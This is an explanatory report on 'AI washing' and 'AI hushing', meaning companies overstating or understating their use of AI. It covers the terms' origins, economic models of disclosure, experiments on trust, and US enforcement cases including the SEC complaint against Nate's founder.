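# AI washing and AI hushing: how companies overstate and understate their use of AI, and what regulators do about it

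## What are AI washing and AI hushing?

AI washing means overstating how much a company uses artificial intelligence or what its AI can do. AI hushing means understating, hiding or denying a company's use of AI. In April 2025, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleged that the founder of the shopping app Nate told investors that AI completed purchases which contractors in a Philippine call centre made by hand (*Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*). Policyholders accuse the US health insurer UnitedHealth of letting an algorithm called nH Predict deny care although its plan documents left such decisions to clinicians, according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's order in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken et al. v. UnitedHealth Group Inc* (2026). Both defendants dispute the accusations, and no court has yet decided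 either case.

Outsiders learn most of what they know about a company's AI from the company itself. Investors use what companies say to value shares, customers use it to choose products, and governments and researchers use it to judge how fast AI is spreading and what harm it does. When a company overstates or understates its use of AI, the error can therefore affect many people besides those who first believed it.

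### Where the words come from

*AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (Elsayed, 2026) traces the term "AI washing" to "greenwashing", which was coined in the 1980s for misleading claims about the environmental merits of a company's products or operations. "AI washing" was in use by 18 July 2017, when Gartner (2017), a firm that advises companies on technology, put it in the headline of a press release. BigDATAwire's *Now Trending* (2017) quoted Gartner's complaint that software vendors were "applying the AI label a little too indiscriminately" and reported its count of more than 1,000 vendors that described themselves as AI vendors or claimed to use AI in their products. "Artificial intelligence" was not among the 100 most common searches on Gartner's website in January 2016, but it ranked seventh by May 2017.

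Two years later the term also covered something closer to fraud. Axios' *The dangers of "AI washing"* (2019) gave the example of Engineer.ai, a start-up that raised nearly $30 million to automate app design while human developers overseas secretly made the apps. Academic writers have since used the term in both the mild and the serious sense. Elhajjar and Itani (2025), in *AI washing*, apply it to companies that misrepresent or exaggerate their AI capabilities for marketing appeal and competitive advantage. Elsayed's typology is broader, ranging from claims about AI that does not exist to published ethics pledges with no policy, board or audit behind them.

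The comparison with greenwashing holds in one important respect, since outsiders cannot easily check either kind of claim. It is weaker in another because, as Elsayed notes, greenwashing appeals to virtue and AI washing to innovation. A reputation for innovation does not please everyone, so a healthcare company may want its investors, but not its patients, to know that it uses an algorithm.

Reporting on layoffs also uses "AI washing" to mean blaming AI for job cuts that have other causes. Manish Jain of the Info-Tech Research Group, an advisory firm, told TechNewsWorld that companies that hired too many people around the pandemic were now using AI as a "façade" for letting them go. A company's explanation for layoffs falls outside the definition above unless the company also says that AI now does the work of the people it laid off.

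### Four cases

*AI-washing* (Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla, 2025) classifies companies by both what they say about AI and what they do with it. The table uses the paper's names, with an invented bank as the example.

| | The company says it uses AI | The company says it does not use AI |
|---|---|---|
| **It uses AI** | Honest affirmation: a bank says that a machine-learning model screens loan applications, and one does. | Deceptive denial: the bank says that only loan officers screen applications, but a model rejects some before an officer sees them. |
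| **It does not use AI** | Deceptive boasting: the bank advertises AI screening, but loan officers do all of it. | Honest negation: the bank says that only loan officers screen applications, and they do. |

The two authors give each deception a clear name, but call both together "AI-washing". They do this because regulators and commentators have looked almost entirely at overstatement, although denying AI use also misleads consumers and, in their experiment, did more damage to a company's standing. That is a good reason to study denial but a weaker one for a shared name, because a reader who sees "AI-washing" cannot tell whether a company has claimed too much or too little.

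In *Caught up in the AI rat race*, a study of US public companies, Ju (2025) uses separate terms for overstating investment in AI (AI washing) and understating it (AI hushing). Ju adds "AI wishing" for companies that announce an intention to invest, or discuss AI in general, without doing anything concrete. The distinction follows earlier accounting research by Baker and colleagues, who separated companies that talk up the diversity of their workforce from those that hide it. Ju's terms are more useful, so this report uses AI washing only for overstatement and AI hushing only for understatement, but extends both to cover the use and abilities of AI as well as investment in it. Talk of plans counts as neither, unless a company presents a plan as something that already works.

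The two papers also differ on intent. Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla define their subject as deceptive behaviour meant to promote a product or avoid scrutiny. Ju compares how a company ranks among its peers in how much it says about its AI investment with how it ranks in the investment itself. On that measure, a talkative company can count as a washer without having said anything false, and a company with a terse annual report can count as a husher even if it had nothing to hide. The broader usage is more practical, since outsiders can sometimes see a gap between what a company says and what it does but can rarely see a motive. "Washing" and "hushing" describe that gap, whether or not anyone meant to deceive, although intent is often decisive in law.

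Real companies also fit the table less neatly than invented ones. Nate had bought AI technology from another firm and hired data scientists to develop it, so "does not use AI" would be a poor description even by the prosecutors' account. They say Nate's claim about how much the AI did was false, alleging that the app's automation rate was "effectively zero percent". Silence is hard to place too, because being told nothing is different from being told a lie. Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla count "not stating" the use of AI as a form of deceptive denial, but the company in their experiment always said something.

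### What counts as using AI

It is hard to judge whether a company's claim to use AI is false because it is unclear what would make it true. "AI has no well-defined meaning," the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan told IEEE Spectrum's *3 Easy Ways to Evaluate AI Claims* (2019). Kozarkiewicz (2025), in *Artificial Deception*, attributes the problem to the word "intelligence", which several scholars say has no formal definition. In 2017 some traditionalists wanted to reserve the term "AI" for machines with human-like cognition, while marketing departments were using it for nearly any analysis of data. Axios offered a rough test, under which a company is probably not using AI if "data analytics" can replace "AI" in its marketing without loss. The test catches empty slogans, but it would also exclude much ordinary machine learning, which is a kind of data analytics.

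The loose definition of AI helps companies that overstate their use of it, because they can relabel a set of fixed rules as "AI-powered". It helps companies that deny using AI just as much, because they can choose a narrow definition that makes the denial easier to defend. Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* reports that the insurer's sister company Optum, when asked about nH Predict, said that physicians made the decisions, "not AI", and that the product was not generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. The second statement can be accurate and still leave open whether a predictive algorithm is AI in the sense a patient would care about.

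Claims about AI are also harder to judge when a company gets its AI from a supplier. Gartner found in 2017 that most companies would rather buy AI than build it. A firm that rents a model does use AI, but it does not have "proprietary AI". An investor may care a great deal about the difference, since a competitor can rent the same model. Nate's alleged pitch included the word "proprietary". A supplier can also add AI to software that its customer has used for years, and the customer may then say in good faith that it uses no AI.

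Companies can also misstate how much of the work people do. Nearly all commercial AI involves some human labour, whether to label data, check results or take over hard cases, so a claim about AI isn't false just because people are involved. Elsayed describes a typical case of AI washing, in which a seller advertises a service as fully autonomous even though it has people in the loop. Conversely, a company can understate the software's role when a person formally makes the decision. Suppose a doctor signs every refusal of treatment but follows the software's recommendation 99 times in 100. The doctor formally decides, but it is doubtful whether the doctor does so in practice. There is no agreed threshold for when the software becomes the decision-maker.

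The scale and timing of AI use also matter. A retailer that has tried a forecasting model in two shops for a month can truthfully say "we use AI to manage our stock", and most readers will assume it means all its shops. Companies seldom have to distinguish between a trial and routine use in annual surveys and company reports.

Readers can avoid some of this confusion by looking only for operational-use statements, in which a company says that it now uses a named kind of AI itself for a named task. "We use a machine-learning model to flag suspicious card payments" qualifies, but "We are embracing the AI revolution" does not, because it names neither a kind of AI nor a task. The statement about card payments gives an outsider something to check, although it leaves out who built the model, how many payments pass through it, and how often an employee overrules it.

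### Where companies talk about AI

Companies make these statements in many places, to readers who want different things from them.

| Channel | What it typically contains about AI | Main readers |
|---|---|---|
| Annual report | Descriptions of the business, spending and strategy; risk factors, which are passages warning investors of what could harm the company | Shareholders, analysts, securities regulators |
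| Earnings call | Executives' account of the quarter and their answers to questions | Analysts, shareholders, journalists |
| Pitch materials | Claims about the technology and how well it works | Venture investors |
| Advertising and product pages | What the product does and how well | Customers, competitors, consumer-protection authorities |
| Contracts and policy documents | Who or what will carry out a service or make a decision | Customers and, after a dispute, courts |
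| Filings with regulators | Technical descriptions, test results, answers to an agency's questions | Agency staff; the public only in some cases |
| Incident reports | What went wrong, and whether AI played a part | Regulators, safety researchers, other companies |

Researchers rely on annual reports and earnings calls because public companies produce them regularly and in comparable form. Ju, for instance, searched them for passages about past AI investment. Such searches miss claims made elsewhere. A private start-up such as Nate holds no public earnings calls, and it made its claims in pitch materials and in answers to investors who were vetting the business. The searches would also miss the plan documents in the UnitedHealth case.

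A company can mention AI in its annual report without saying what it does with the technology. Ju quotes the 2023 report of Smartsheet, a software company, which named AI and machine learning as examples of the fast technical change in its industry and stressed the need to keep up. A simple count of AI terms would include that passage, although it is a warning about competition and contains no statement about operational use.

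A company can engage in AI washing and AI hushing at the same time because it addresses different audiences. For example, an insurer can tell analysts that algorithms are cutting the cost of handling claims and tell policyholders that experienced staff review each claim. Each statement might pass a fact-check on its own, and only someone who reads both would notice how differently they describe the same claims department.

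### The legal vocabulary

A gap between what a company says about its AI and what it does is not unlawful in itself. The main US laws that apply were not created for AI. They are the rules against securities fraud, which protect investors, and consumer-protection law, which protects buyers. *The First Real Test*, by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, describes the AI cases of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US securities regulator, as familiar legal theories applied to a new class of companies. Six terms recur in these cases and in consumer-protection cases about AI.

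- Material: important enough that a reasonable investor would weigh it in a decision. Consumer law has a parallel test for buyers. If a start-up sells automated shopping, it is material whether software or people complete the orders; the AI tool that books its meeting rooms is not.
- Half-truth: a statement that is accurate in itself but misleads because of what it leaves out. "Our AI reads every insurance claim" is a half-truth if clerks then read every claim again and ignore the software's result.
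- Pure omission: silence on a subject about which the company has said nothing that the silence makes misleading. A retailer that sets prices with an algorithm, and has never said anything about how it sets them, has made a pure omission.
- Puffery: praise too vague for anyone to test, which courts do not treat as a false statement of fact. "Revolutionary AI" is puffery, whereas "our AI completes 95% of orders without human help" is a claim of fact.
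- Scienter: intent to deceive, or recklessness about the truth, which most securities-fraud claims must show. An executive who has just seen an automation rate near zero and tells investors it is 95% has scienter; one who repeats an engineer's honest mistake probably does not.
- Substantiation: the advertiser's duty to hold evidence for a factual claim before making it. A company that advertises its AI detector as 98% accurate needs tests that support the figure on the day the advertisement appears.

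These rules apply more easily to washing than to hushing, because overstating AI use requires a claim that a court or an agency can compare with the facts, while a company that hushes may have said nothing. Much then depends on whether the company has made a pure omission or told a half-truth. A single sentence can turn the first into the second, as when the retailer with the pricing algorithm says on its website that experienced buyers choose every price.

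## Why would a company overstate or understate its use of AI?

A company has a reason to misdescribe its use of AI whenever it expects to gain more than it loses by doing so. The gain is the money that overstating attracts or the trouble that understating avoids. The expected loss depends on how likely someone is to find out and how much damage would follow.

### Weighing the gain against the risk

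A company can expect to profit from overstating its use of AI when the expected gain in funding, share price or sales is greater than the expected loss from being caught. The gain can be large. Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla cite an estimate that start-ups that mention AI attract 15 to 50% more investment than others, although some of that difference may arise because start-ups with better technology are more likely to mention it.

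A company gains by understating its use of AI when the costs it avoids are greater than its expected loss from being found out. Rules on automated decisions may require audits and paperwork. People rejected by a model may sue, and rivals may copy a method once they know it works. Customers may also go elsewhere. Only 32% of Americans trust AI, according to the 2025 Edelman Trust Barometer, a survey cited in UVA Darden's *AI disclosure dilemma*.

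The table works through one example of each. All the companies and figures in it are invented.

| | Overstating | Understating |
|---|---|---|
| **The claim** | A bookkeeping start-up tells investors that AI does its clients' accounts, but clerks do most of them. | A recruitment agency tells applicants that recruiters read every application, but a model rejects most of them unread. |
| **Gain** | $6 million in extra value for the founders | $1.4 million in a year: $0.3 million in compliance costs, $0.4 million in lawsuits, $0.6 million in lost business and $0.1 million in leaks to rivals |
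| **Chance of discovery** | 10% | 5% in a year |
| **Loss if discovered** | $40 million | $20 million |
| **Expected loss** | $4 million | $1 million |
| **Net expected gain** | $2 million | $0.4 million |

The start-up can expect to gain from misstating its use of AI unless the chance of discovery exceeds 15%, and the agency unless it exceeds 7%. Better detection or heavier penalties would turn either gain into an expected loss.

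Whether overstating is worthwhile also depends on how much of the loss falls on the person deciding. Suppose the start-up's founders would bear only a quarter of the $40 million loss and their investors the rest. The founders would then expect to gain from overstating as long as the chance of discovery was below 60%. A manager who expects to leave before anyone checks has even less reason to worry about discovery.

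A company often risks less by staying silent about its use of AI than by lying about it. An agency that doesn't mention that it screens applicants with an AI model may avoid most of the same problems as one that denies it, and an applicant who later learns of the model has no false statement to quote. One would therefore expect more AI hushing by omission than by outright denial.

Few managers formally calculate whether overstating their AI is worth the risk. Drawing on psychological research on self-justification, Ju suggests that managers who overstate their AI tell themselves the claim will attract the capital needed to make it true. A founder who reasons this way will see almost no chance of being caught, because they expect the claim to be true soon.

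### Why silence survives

Economists have studied for decades why managers keep some of what they know from investors. In *Essays on Disclosure*, Verrecchia (2001) calls this research "discretionary-based disclosure". Verrecchia's 1983 model addresses a puzzle: if telling the truth costs nothing, companies should not stay silent for long. Those with the best news speak up first, investors then think less of the silent ones, and the best of those speak up in turn, until only the company with the worst news has anything to hide.

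This process stops when disclosure has a cost. Suppose that each company knows what its AI is worth, but investors know only that any value from $0 to $100 million is equally likely. Disclosing the value costs a company $10 million because rivals learn from what it reveals. If every company below some value x, in millions of dollars, stays silent, investors will value a silent company at that group's average, x/2. A company at the threshold does equally well either way, so x − 10 = x/2, which gives x = 20. Companies whose AI is worth less than $20 million therefore stay silent. If disclosure costs $30 million, the threshold rises to $60 million and more than half of all companies stay silent.

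The numbers are invented, but they follow Verrecchia's result, summarised in Richarson (2001), *Discretionary Disclosure*, that the threshold rises with the cost. On this view, hushing should be most common where rivals learn most from a disclosure, or where admitting to AI use brings the most compliance work. The example assumes that every company faces the same cost, but if the most valuable AI is also what rivals would most like to copy, the strongest companies have a reason to hush as well.

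Richardson also reports Verrecchia's later finding that managers withhold less when their information is more precise, because withholding it then hurts the company more. Many companies have only a rough idea of what their AI contributes, which makes it easier for them to say nothing.

Dye's 1985 model reaches a similar result without any cost of disclosure. Investors cannot be sure that the manager has any information to reveal. Silence might mean bad news or no news, so they don't assume the worst. For example, an insurer that never mentions algorithms may not use any. Silence should protect companies less as AI spreads, because once investors and customers assume that every insurer uses it, they will start to suspect that silent insurers are hiding something.

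Competition can lead companies to overstate or understate their use of AI. Ju argues that managers weigh the benefits of talking about AI, such as a higher valuation or a reputation that deters new entrants, against what rivals would learn. When rivals invest more in technology, a company tends to increase its own spending on AI. It is washing if its claims about AI rise faster than that spending, and hushing if it raises them more slowly or cuts them. A company can therefore become a husher even while it says more about AI every year. In Ju's data on US companies, washing was the usual response to this pressure.

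Ju's example of leakage to rivals is less convincing. Microsoft revealed in 2021 that it was combining OpenAI's GPT-3 language model with its cloud service, and Ju connects this with Google's decision to speed up its own work and launch the chatbot Bard in 2023. But OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google launched Bard in response to it. Google probably learned more from ChatGPT than from Microsoft's disclosure.

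### Why boasting is cheap

The models of Verrecchia and Dye explain why a company might keep quiet about its AI, but not why it would claim to have AI that doesn't exist, because they assume that whatever a manager reveals is true.

Michael Spence's 1973 work on signalling comes closer to explaining why companies overstate their use of AI. Investors can learn from a signal only if it is harder for a weak company to send than for a strong one. Hiring 50 machine-learning engineers is a useful signal, since a company with no work for them would waste their salaries. Saying "we use AI" on an earnings call is equally easy for every company. Wen and Guo (2026) argue in *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* that generative AI has made the problem worse, because any company can now produce a sophisticated account of its technology whether or not the technology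 exists. They are probably right about long technical documents, but short claims were easy to make well before that, as the thousand vendors that Gartner counted in 2017 show.

If companies without AI can claim to use it as easily as companies that have it, investors should learn to discount such claims, and companies with real AI should turn to evidence that is hard to fake, such as patents, specialist staff or independent tests. Penalties also help honest companies, because they make false claims riskier than true ones.

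Jeremy Stein's work on short-sighted management explains why companies might still have a reason to talk about AI even when investors discount such talk. Stein (1988), in *Takeover Threats and Managerial Myopia*, considers shareholders who cannot see what a company is worth. A temporary fall in earnings can leave its shares underpriced and let a bidder buy it cheaply, so managers protect this year's profit at the expense of later profits.

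Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, extends the argument to any manager who cares about today's share price. The manager can secretly raise this year's earnings by giving up larger earnings next year, for instance by cutting customer service. Inflation of earnings then continues up to the point where

c′(b) = (1 + r)/(1 − π) × (1 + πα/r).

Here c′(b) is what the company gives up next year for the last extra dollar it reports this year, r is the discount rate, π is the share of the manager's stock that will be sold at today's price, and α is the weight investors give to current earnings when they forecast later ones. If π is zero, the manager gives up no more than 1 + r, which is the efficient amount. With invented values of 10% for r, 0.1 for π and 0.5 for α, the manager will give up as much as $1.83 next year for a dollar now, when $1.10 would be efficient.

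Investors in this model expect the inflation and subtract it, so they are not fooled. But they would make the same subtraction for a manager who stopped inflating, which would leave the company's shares undervalued. Stein compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would do better if nobody inflated, but any manager who stopped alone would do worse.

If AI claims replace earnings in Stein's 1988 model, the model implies that companies will keep exaggerating even when investors discount what they say, and that an honest company will look weaker than it is. It also implies more exaggeration where managers have more at stake in the current share price. Li (2025), in *AI Washing*, a study of US earnings calls, applies the model in this way and finds that companies whose chief executives gain most from a rising share price talked more about AI after ChatGPT's release without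 a matching rise in AI staff. Wen and Guo cite research by Anand and colleagues that found inflated AI claims concentrated just before companies issued shares, when the current price matters most. The analogy is imperfect because Stein's manager sacrifices real investments, whereas a manager who only exaggerates about AI gives up nothing until somebody checks, which if anything makes exaggeration more tempting.

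### Telling investors one thing and customers another

A company that tells analysts one thing and policyholders another, like the insurer described earlier, weighs the benefits and risks of disclosing its use of AI separately for each audience. Investors may reward a company for automating a task, while applicants may resent the automation, regulators may attach duties to it, and employees may fear for their jobs.

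Suppose the invented recruitment agency tells investors that its model handles 95% of applications, when the true figure is 70%, and this adds $2 million to the agency's value. It keeps telling applicants that recruiters read every application, which still saves $1.4 million. The two statements contradict each other, so anyone who sees both has reason to be suspicious. This doubles the chance of discovery to 10% and raises the expected loss from $1 million to $2 million. The agency still comes out $1.4 million ahead, compared with $0.4 million from hushing alone.

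Telling different audiences different things about AI works only if they don't compare what they hear. Wen and Guo describe companies that use legally cautious language in annual reports and put their bolder claims about AI into promotional material, investor-day videos and social media. This description is the premise of a detection system they built for Chinese listed companies, which compares text, images and video. The description is better evidence that companies can do this than of how many do. Employees are the hardest audience to keep separate, since they may hear the pitch to investors and also see how the work gets done.

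### An experiment on discovered lies

What a company would lose if it were found out is the hardest part of the calculation to estimate. Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla measured one part of that loss, the reaction of customers. They recruited 401 US participants through Prolific, an online research platform, and asked them to imagine shopping for health insurance. Each participant read that a fictitious insurer, PWXL, claimed either to use AI in providing its services or not to use it. Participants then read that they had fallen ill a few months later and received less cover than expected, and that PWXL either had or had not used AI to calculate the cover. About 100 people read each of the four combinations.

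Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, their attitude to the company, how likely they were to renew and how betrayed they felt.

| What the insurer said and did | Attitude | Likelihood of renewing | Betrayal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said it used AI, and did (honest affirmation) | 2.49 | 2.04 | 5.06 |
| Said it used AI, but did not (deceptive boasting) | 2.44 | 2.22 | 5.20 |
| Said it did not use AI, but did (deceptive denial) | 2.12 | 1.95 | 5.51 |
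| Said it did not use AI, and did not (honest negation) | 3.39 | 3.06 | 4.37 |

The two researchers compared each lying company with an honest one that had made the same statement. Denial lowered attitude from 3.39 to 2.12, a large effect of 0.97 standard deviations. It also lowered the likelihood of renewing by 0.78 standard deviations and raised betrayal by 0.85. Boasting made no statistically significant difference to any of the three measures. Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla suggest that people expect companies to boast about AI and can think of ordinary commercial reasons for it, but suspect a company that hides AI of covering something up.

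A company deciding what to say faces a different comparison, because it already knows whether it uses AI. If PWXL uses AI, it can admit it (2.49) or deny it and be caught (2.12). The gap is 0.37 points, about 0.3 standard deviations, and the likelihood of renewing barely changes. If PWXL does not use AI, it can say so (3.39) or boast that it does and be caught (2.44), a drop of 0.95 points. By this comparison, the discovered boast did more harm than the discovered denial. Most of the gap between denial and honest negation reflects the use of AI itself, since the insurer that admitted using AI scored 0.90 points below the one that truthfully said it did not.

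Participants always learned the truth, so the experiment did not test what happens when a denial goes undetected. As a rough guess, if customers treated an undetected denier like the honest insurer without AI, denying the use of AI would lead to a better average customer attitude than admitting it, unless the chance of discovery was above about 71%. This estimate leaves out fines, lawsuits and reactions from anyone but customers, but it shows that companies can be strongly tempted to deny using AI even when discovery brings the worst rating of all.

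Two other features of the study limit how far its results apply to companies in general. The customer was disappointed with their cover in every scenario, which gave participants a reason to blame the AI, and a satisfied customer might have cared much less. People also have particular reason to fear automated refusals in health insurance. The researchers argue that the results should apply to other industries because they held after adjusting for participants' prior views of insurance and AI. But that adjustment cannot show how the same people would react to a clothes shop.

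The wording may also have favoured the company that boasted. An insurer that calculates cover without AI has not strictly lied by claiming to use AI "in providing their services", because it could use AI for something else. The denial can't be defended this way, because using AI to calculate cover is enough to make it false. Most participants did not draw this distinction, though, as 91 of the 100 in the boasting group agreed that the company did not use AI.

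### What openness costs

The low score for honest affirmation fits other research on people who admit to using AI at work. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, including students, legal analysts, hiring managers and investors. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, reports that disclosure lowered trust in every experiment. Students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned that he or she used AI for grading, and clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed using AI 20% less. Investors trusted firms 18% less when their advertisements disclosed AI use, so although investors reward talk of AI, they do not welcome every use of it. Trust still fell when the disclosure was worded more gently, such as with a note that a person had checked the result.

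Schilke and Reimann attribute the effect to legitimacy, because people still expect human effort in writing and thinking and see work done with AI as a departure from the norm. In a follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (Schilke and Reimann, 2026), they tested this by asking 94 people to imagine working in a warehouse and showing them a dismissal notice from the managing director to a colleague. Those who saw that the director had drafted it with ChatGPT rated their trust at 2.38 on average, against 2.81 among those who saw no mention of AI (d = 0.46). The disclosure made the director's conduct seem less typical, and the director then seemed less committed and less authentic. Another experiment by the same researchers found the same pattern. However, most people would want a human to write a dismissal notice.

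*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* found a similar effect in 16 preregistered experiments with 27,491 participants, who rated creative writing lower when they believed that AI had written it or helped to write it. MediaCat's *AI disclosure* reports on eight studies by Patil and Rice, some using real advertising data from Meta, in which disclosing AI use cut the share of people who clicked on an advertisement by 2.23 percentage points. The effect was stronger for handmade products and weaker when the advertisement stressed machine efficiency.

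Hiding AI use can still damage trust more than admitting it if the concealment is discovered. In University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025), Schilke and Reimann write that trust fell most when someone used AI quietly and others found out. Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla's ratings were also lower for exposed denial than for honest admission. In addition, 82% of Canadians told IBM that they would trust a brand less if it had hidden its AI use, according to the Canadian Marketing Association's *The AI disclosure paradox* (2026). A company that hushes therefore risks a larger loss of trust to avoid the smaller, certain loss that comes with disclosure. Whether that risk is worth taking depends mainly on the chance of exposure, which none of these experiments measured.

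Disclosing AI use isn't always harmful either. *Disclaimer! This content is AI-generated* (2025), an advertising experiment with 304 participants, found that disclosure lowered trust by one psychological route and raised it by another. Disclosure can also help when people already suspect AI. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) reports a finding by Akpinar and colleagues that readers of research abstracts wondered who had written the text when a disclosure was missing, while a disclosure removed that doubt and raised trust. The Canadian Marketing Association cites evidence that mentioning AI made people less willing to buy from unknown brands but more willing to buy from familiar ones.

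The amount of detail in a disclosure may also affect trust. Prajod (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, gave 40 people news articles to read with no disclosure of AI use, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one. Only the detailed disclosure lowered their trust, although both kinds made them check sources more often. If larger studies confirm this, companies will have a reason to admit to using AI in a single line without saying what it does.

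Much of this research concerns text and advertisements made with generative AI. Customers might react more strongly to an algorithm that sets prices or refuses claims, or not react at all if they never notice it. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) points out that the disclosure experiments it reviews, including those by Schilke and Reimann, used only US, Dutch and UK samples.

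The penalty may also be shrinking. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) combined 440 results from experiments with 76,142 people over two decades and found a small average aversion to AI (d = −0.21). The aversion was weaker in more realistic studies and came close to zero in the most recent years. If that trend continues, fear of losing customers will become a weaker reason for hushing. Compliance costs, lawsuits and rivals would still give companies reasons to keep quiet.

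## What have securities regulators, prosecutors and shareholders done about overstated AI?

In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can bring a civil case against a company that overstates its AI to investors, seeking fines, the return of profits and bans on running public companies. The Justice Department can bring criminal charges, which can lead to prison, and shareholders can sue for their losses. The best-known government cases since 2024 have mostly ended in settlements or guilty pleas, so judges and juries have rarely had to decide when a claim about AI becomes fraud.

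### The law behind the cases

The SEC brought similar cases about other technologies long before it turned to AI. Quinn Emanuel's survey begins with Theranos, a blood-testing company that raised more than $700 million by claiming that its own analyser could run a wide range of tests on a few drops of blood. The SEC alleged in 2018 that Theranos processed most samples on modified commercial machines. In 2021 the vehicle maker Nikola paid $125 million to settle a case that involved a video of a prototype that appeared to be driving along a road but was rolling downhill. Both companies allegedly claimed that their technology could do something that it could not, or that they achieved by other means.

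Most cases about AI rely on Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 and the SEC's Rule 10b-5, which prohibit false statements of material fact, half-truths and deceptive schemes in connection with buying or selling securities. Section 17(a) of the Securities Act of 1933 covers similar conduct by people who offer or sell securities. Both sections apply to private start-ups as well as listed companies. The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 also imposes duties on investment advisers to their clients and requires advisers to have procedures to prevent violations.

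The laws differ in what the accuser must prove about the defendant's state of mind. Under Rule 10b-5, both the SEC and shareholders must show scienter, meaning intent to deceive or recklessness, but parts of Section 17(a) allow the SEC to win by showing negligence. An executive who carelessly repeats a marketing department's claim about AI could therefore lose to the SEC but defeat a shareholder lawsuit. Prosecutors have the hardest task because they must prove criminal intent beyond a reasonable doubt.

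| Case | What the defendant said | What the authorities say was true | Legal basis | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia, March 2024 | AI and machine learning predicted which companies would succeed | The firm did not have the AI capabilities it advertised | Investment Advisers Act | Settlement with a $225,000 penalty |
| Global Predictions, March 2024 | The firm was the first regulated AI financial adviser | The claims about its AI were false and misleading | Investment Advisers Act | Settlement with a $175,000 penalty |
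| Joonko, June 2024 | An AI recruitment start-up had more than 100 customers | Its founder had inflated customer numbers and revenue | Securities fraud, with parallel criminal charges | Civil and criminal charges against the founder |
| Kubient, September 2024 | An AI tool caught about 300% more advertising fraud than rival products | The company had analysed no actual data to support the claim | Securities fraud, with parallel criminal charges | Guilty plea by the former chief executive; a year and a day in prison |
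| Rimar Capital, October 2024 | The firm had an AI-driven trading platform | It had misrepresented the platform and its use of AI | Securities and investment-adviser fraud | Settlement with $310,000 in penalties |
| Presto Automation, January 2025 | The company's own AI took restaurant orders without human help | It first used another firm's technology, and people later helped with most orders | Securities fraud and company reporting rules | Settlement without a penalty |
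| Nate, April 2025 | Proprietary AI completed online purchases | Contractors completed them by hand | Securities fraud and wire fraud | Not-guilty plea by the founder |
| *United States v. Chidambaran*, April 2026 | A technology company provided AI-driven business automation | Its officers had made misleading statements about its finances | Criminal indictment | Indictment of the officers |

### Settlements over claims about AI

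The earliest of these cases were against Delphia and Global Predictions, and in both the SEC objected to what the firm said about the AI itself. Delphia told clients that its technology could "predict which companies and trends are about to make it big". Global Predictions advertised "expert AI-driven forecasts". The SEC concluded that both firms had made false and misleading claims and that neither had adequate procedures to prevent them. The firms accepted a formal censure and promised not to repeat the violations, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

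Rimar Capital's case resembled theirs, but it involved investors in the business as well as clients. According to the SEC's orders, the firm's owner and a board member raised nearly $4 million from 45 investors using false statements about an AI trading platform. They too settled without admitting or denying the findings.

Presto's case was less clear-cut because its product did use AI. The Nasdaq-listed company sold a speech-recognition system that took orders at drive-through restaurants. The SEC objected that Presto did not disclose to investors that another company owned and operated the technology in the first systems it installed. It also objected that Presto later said its own version removed the need for human order-takers, when staff still had to step in on the vast majority of orders. A company can therefore get into trouble over AI that exists if it misleads investors about who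 built it or how much of the work people do. The SEC imposed no fine, taking into account Presto's cooperation and weak finances.

These penalties were small by the standards of securities enforcement. If a $225,000 fine were the only cost, a company would profit from any false claim that brought in more than that, even if it was certain to be caught, so fines alone would not deter a start-up that hopes to raise millions. Companies that settle also pay lawyers and may lose customers and investors.

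### When the lie is about something else

Some cases that lawyers class as AI washing are mainly about something other than AI. The SEC alleged that Joonko's founder, Ilit Raz, lied about the company's customers, revenue and number of job candidates. An SEC official called the alleged scheme "old school fraud using new school buzzwords". A company that didn't use AI could have told the same lies, although the AI label may have made investors more willing to believe them.

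The criminal case against the officers in *United States v. Chidambaran* seems to be of the same kind. Quinn Emanuel says the alleged misstatements were about the company's finances, so the case may have little to do with whether its AI worked. In a similar case from 2024, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California alleges that Baba Nadimpalli, the founder of the AI start-up SKAEL, raised more than $40 million while misstating the company's revenue and sales (*Founder And Former CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Start-Up SKAEL Charged*).

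Kubient's product, KAI, was supposed to detect when software, rather than people, was viewing online advertisements. In the documents for its stock-market listing, Kubient said that KAI had processed "hundreds of millions of rows of data in real-time". The SEC alleged that the company had no actual data behind its results, and charged its former chief executive, Paul Roberts, with fraud and lying to auditors. Roberts pleaded guilty in the parallel criminal case and was sentenced to prison. His sentence shows that false claims about AI can contribute to serious criminal liability. But prosecutors described the crime as accounting fraud, so the sentence is a poor guide to what someone might receive for exaggerating AI alone.

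Counting all eight cases in the table as AI washing would overstate the extent of enforcement against false claims about AI. Only five (Delphia, Global Predictions, Rimar, Presto and Nate) are mainly about what the AI did or whether it existed.

### The Nate case

The most detailed account of alleged AI washing is the SEC's (2025) complaint against Albert Saniger, the founder of Nate. Prosecutors make largely the same allegations, and Saniger denies the criminal charges.

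Saniger founded Nate in 2018 to simplify online shopping. A user who wanted a pair of trainers would tap once, and the app would choose the size, enter the address and payment details, and complete the order. Saniger started looking for investors in the spring of 2019. He pitched Nate as "able to transact online without human intervention" and told one venture fund that an average order took ten seconds.

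An employee of another fund asked Saniger how often a person needed to get involved. He replied in February 2020 that the automation alone succeeded between 93% and 97% of the time, assuming Nate's users represented the whole world, and more than 99% of the time for the company's target customers. According to the SEC, workers were then completing virtually all orders by hand. The two funds each invested $4 million within five weeks of his reply.

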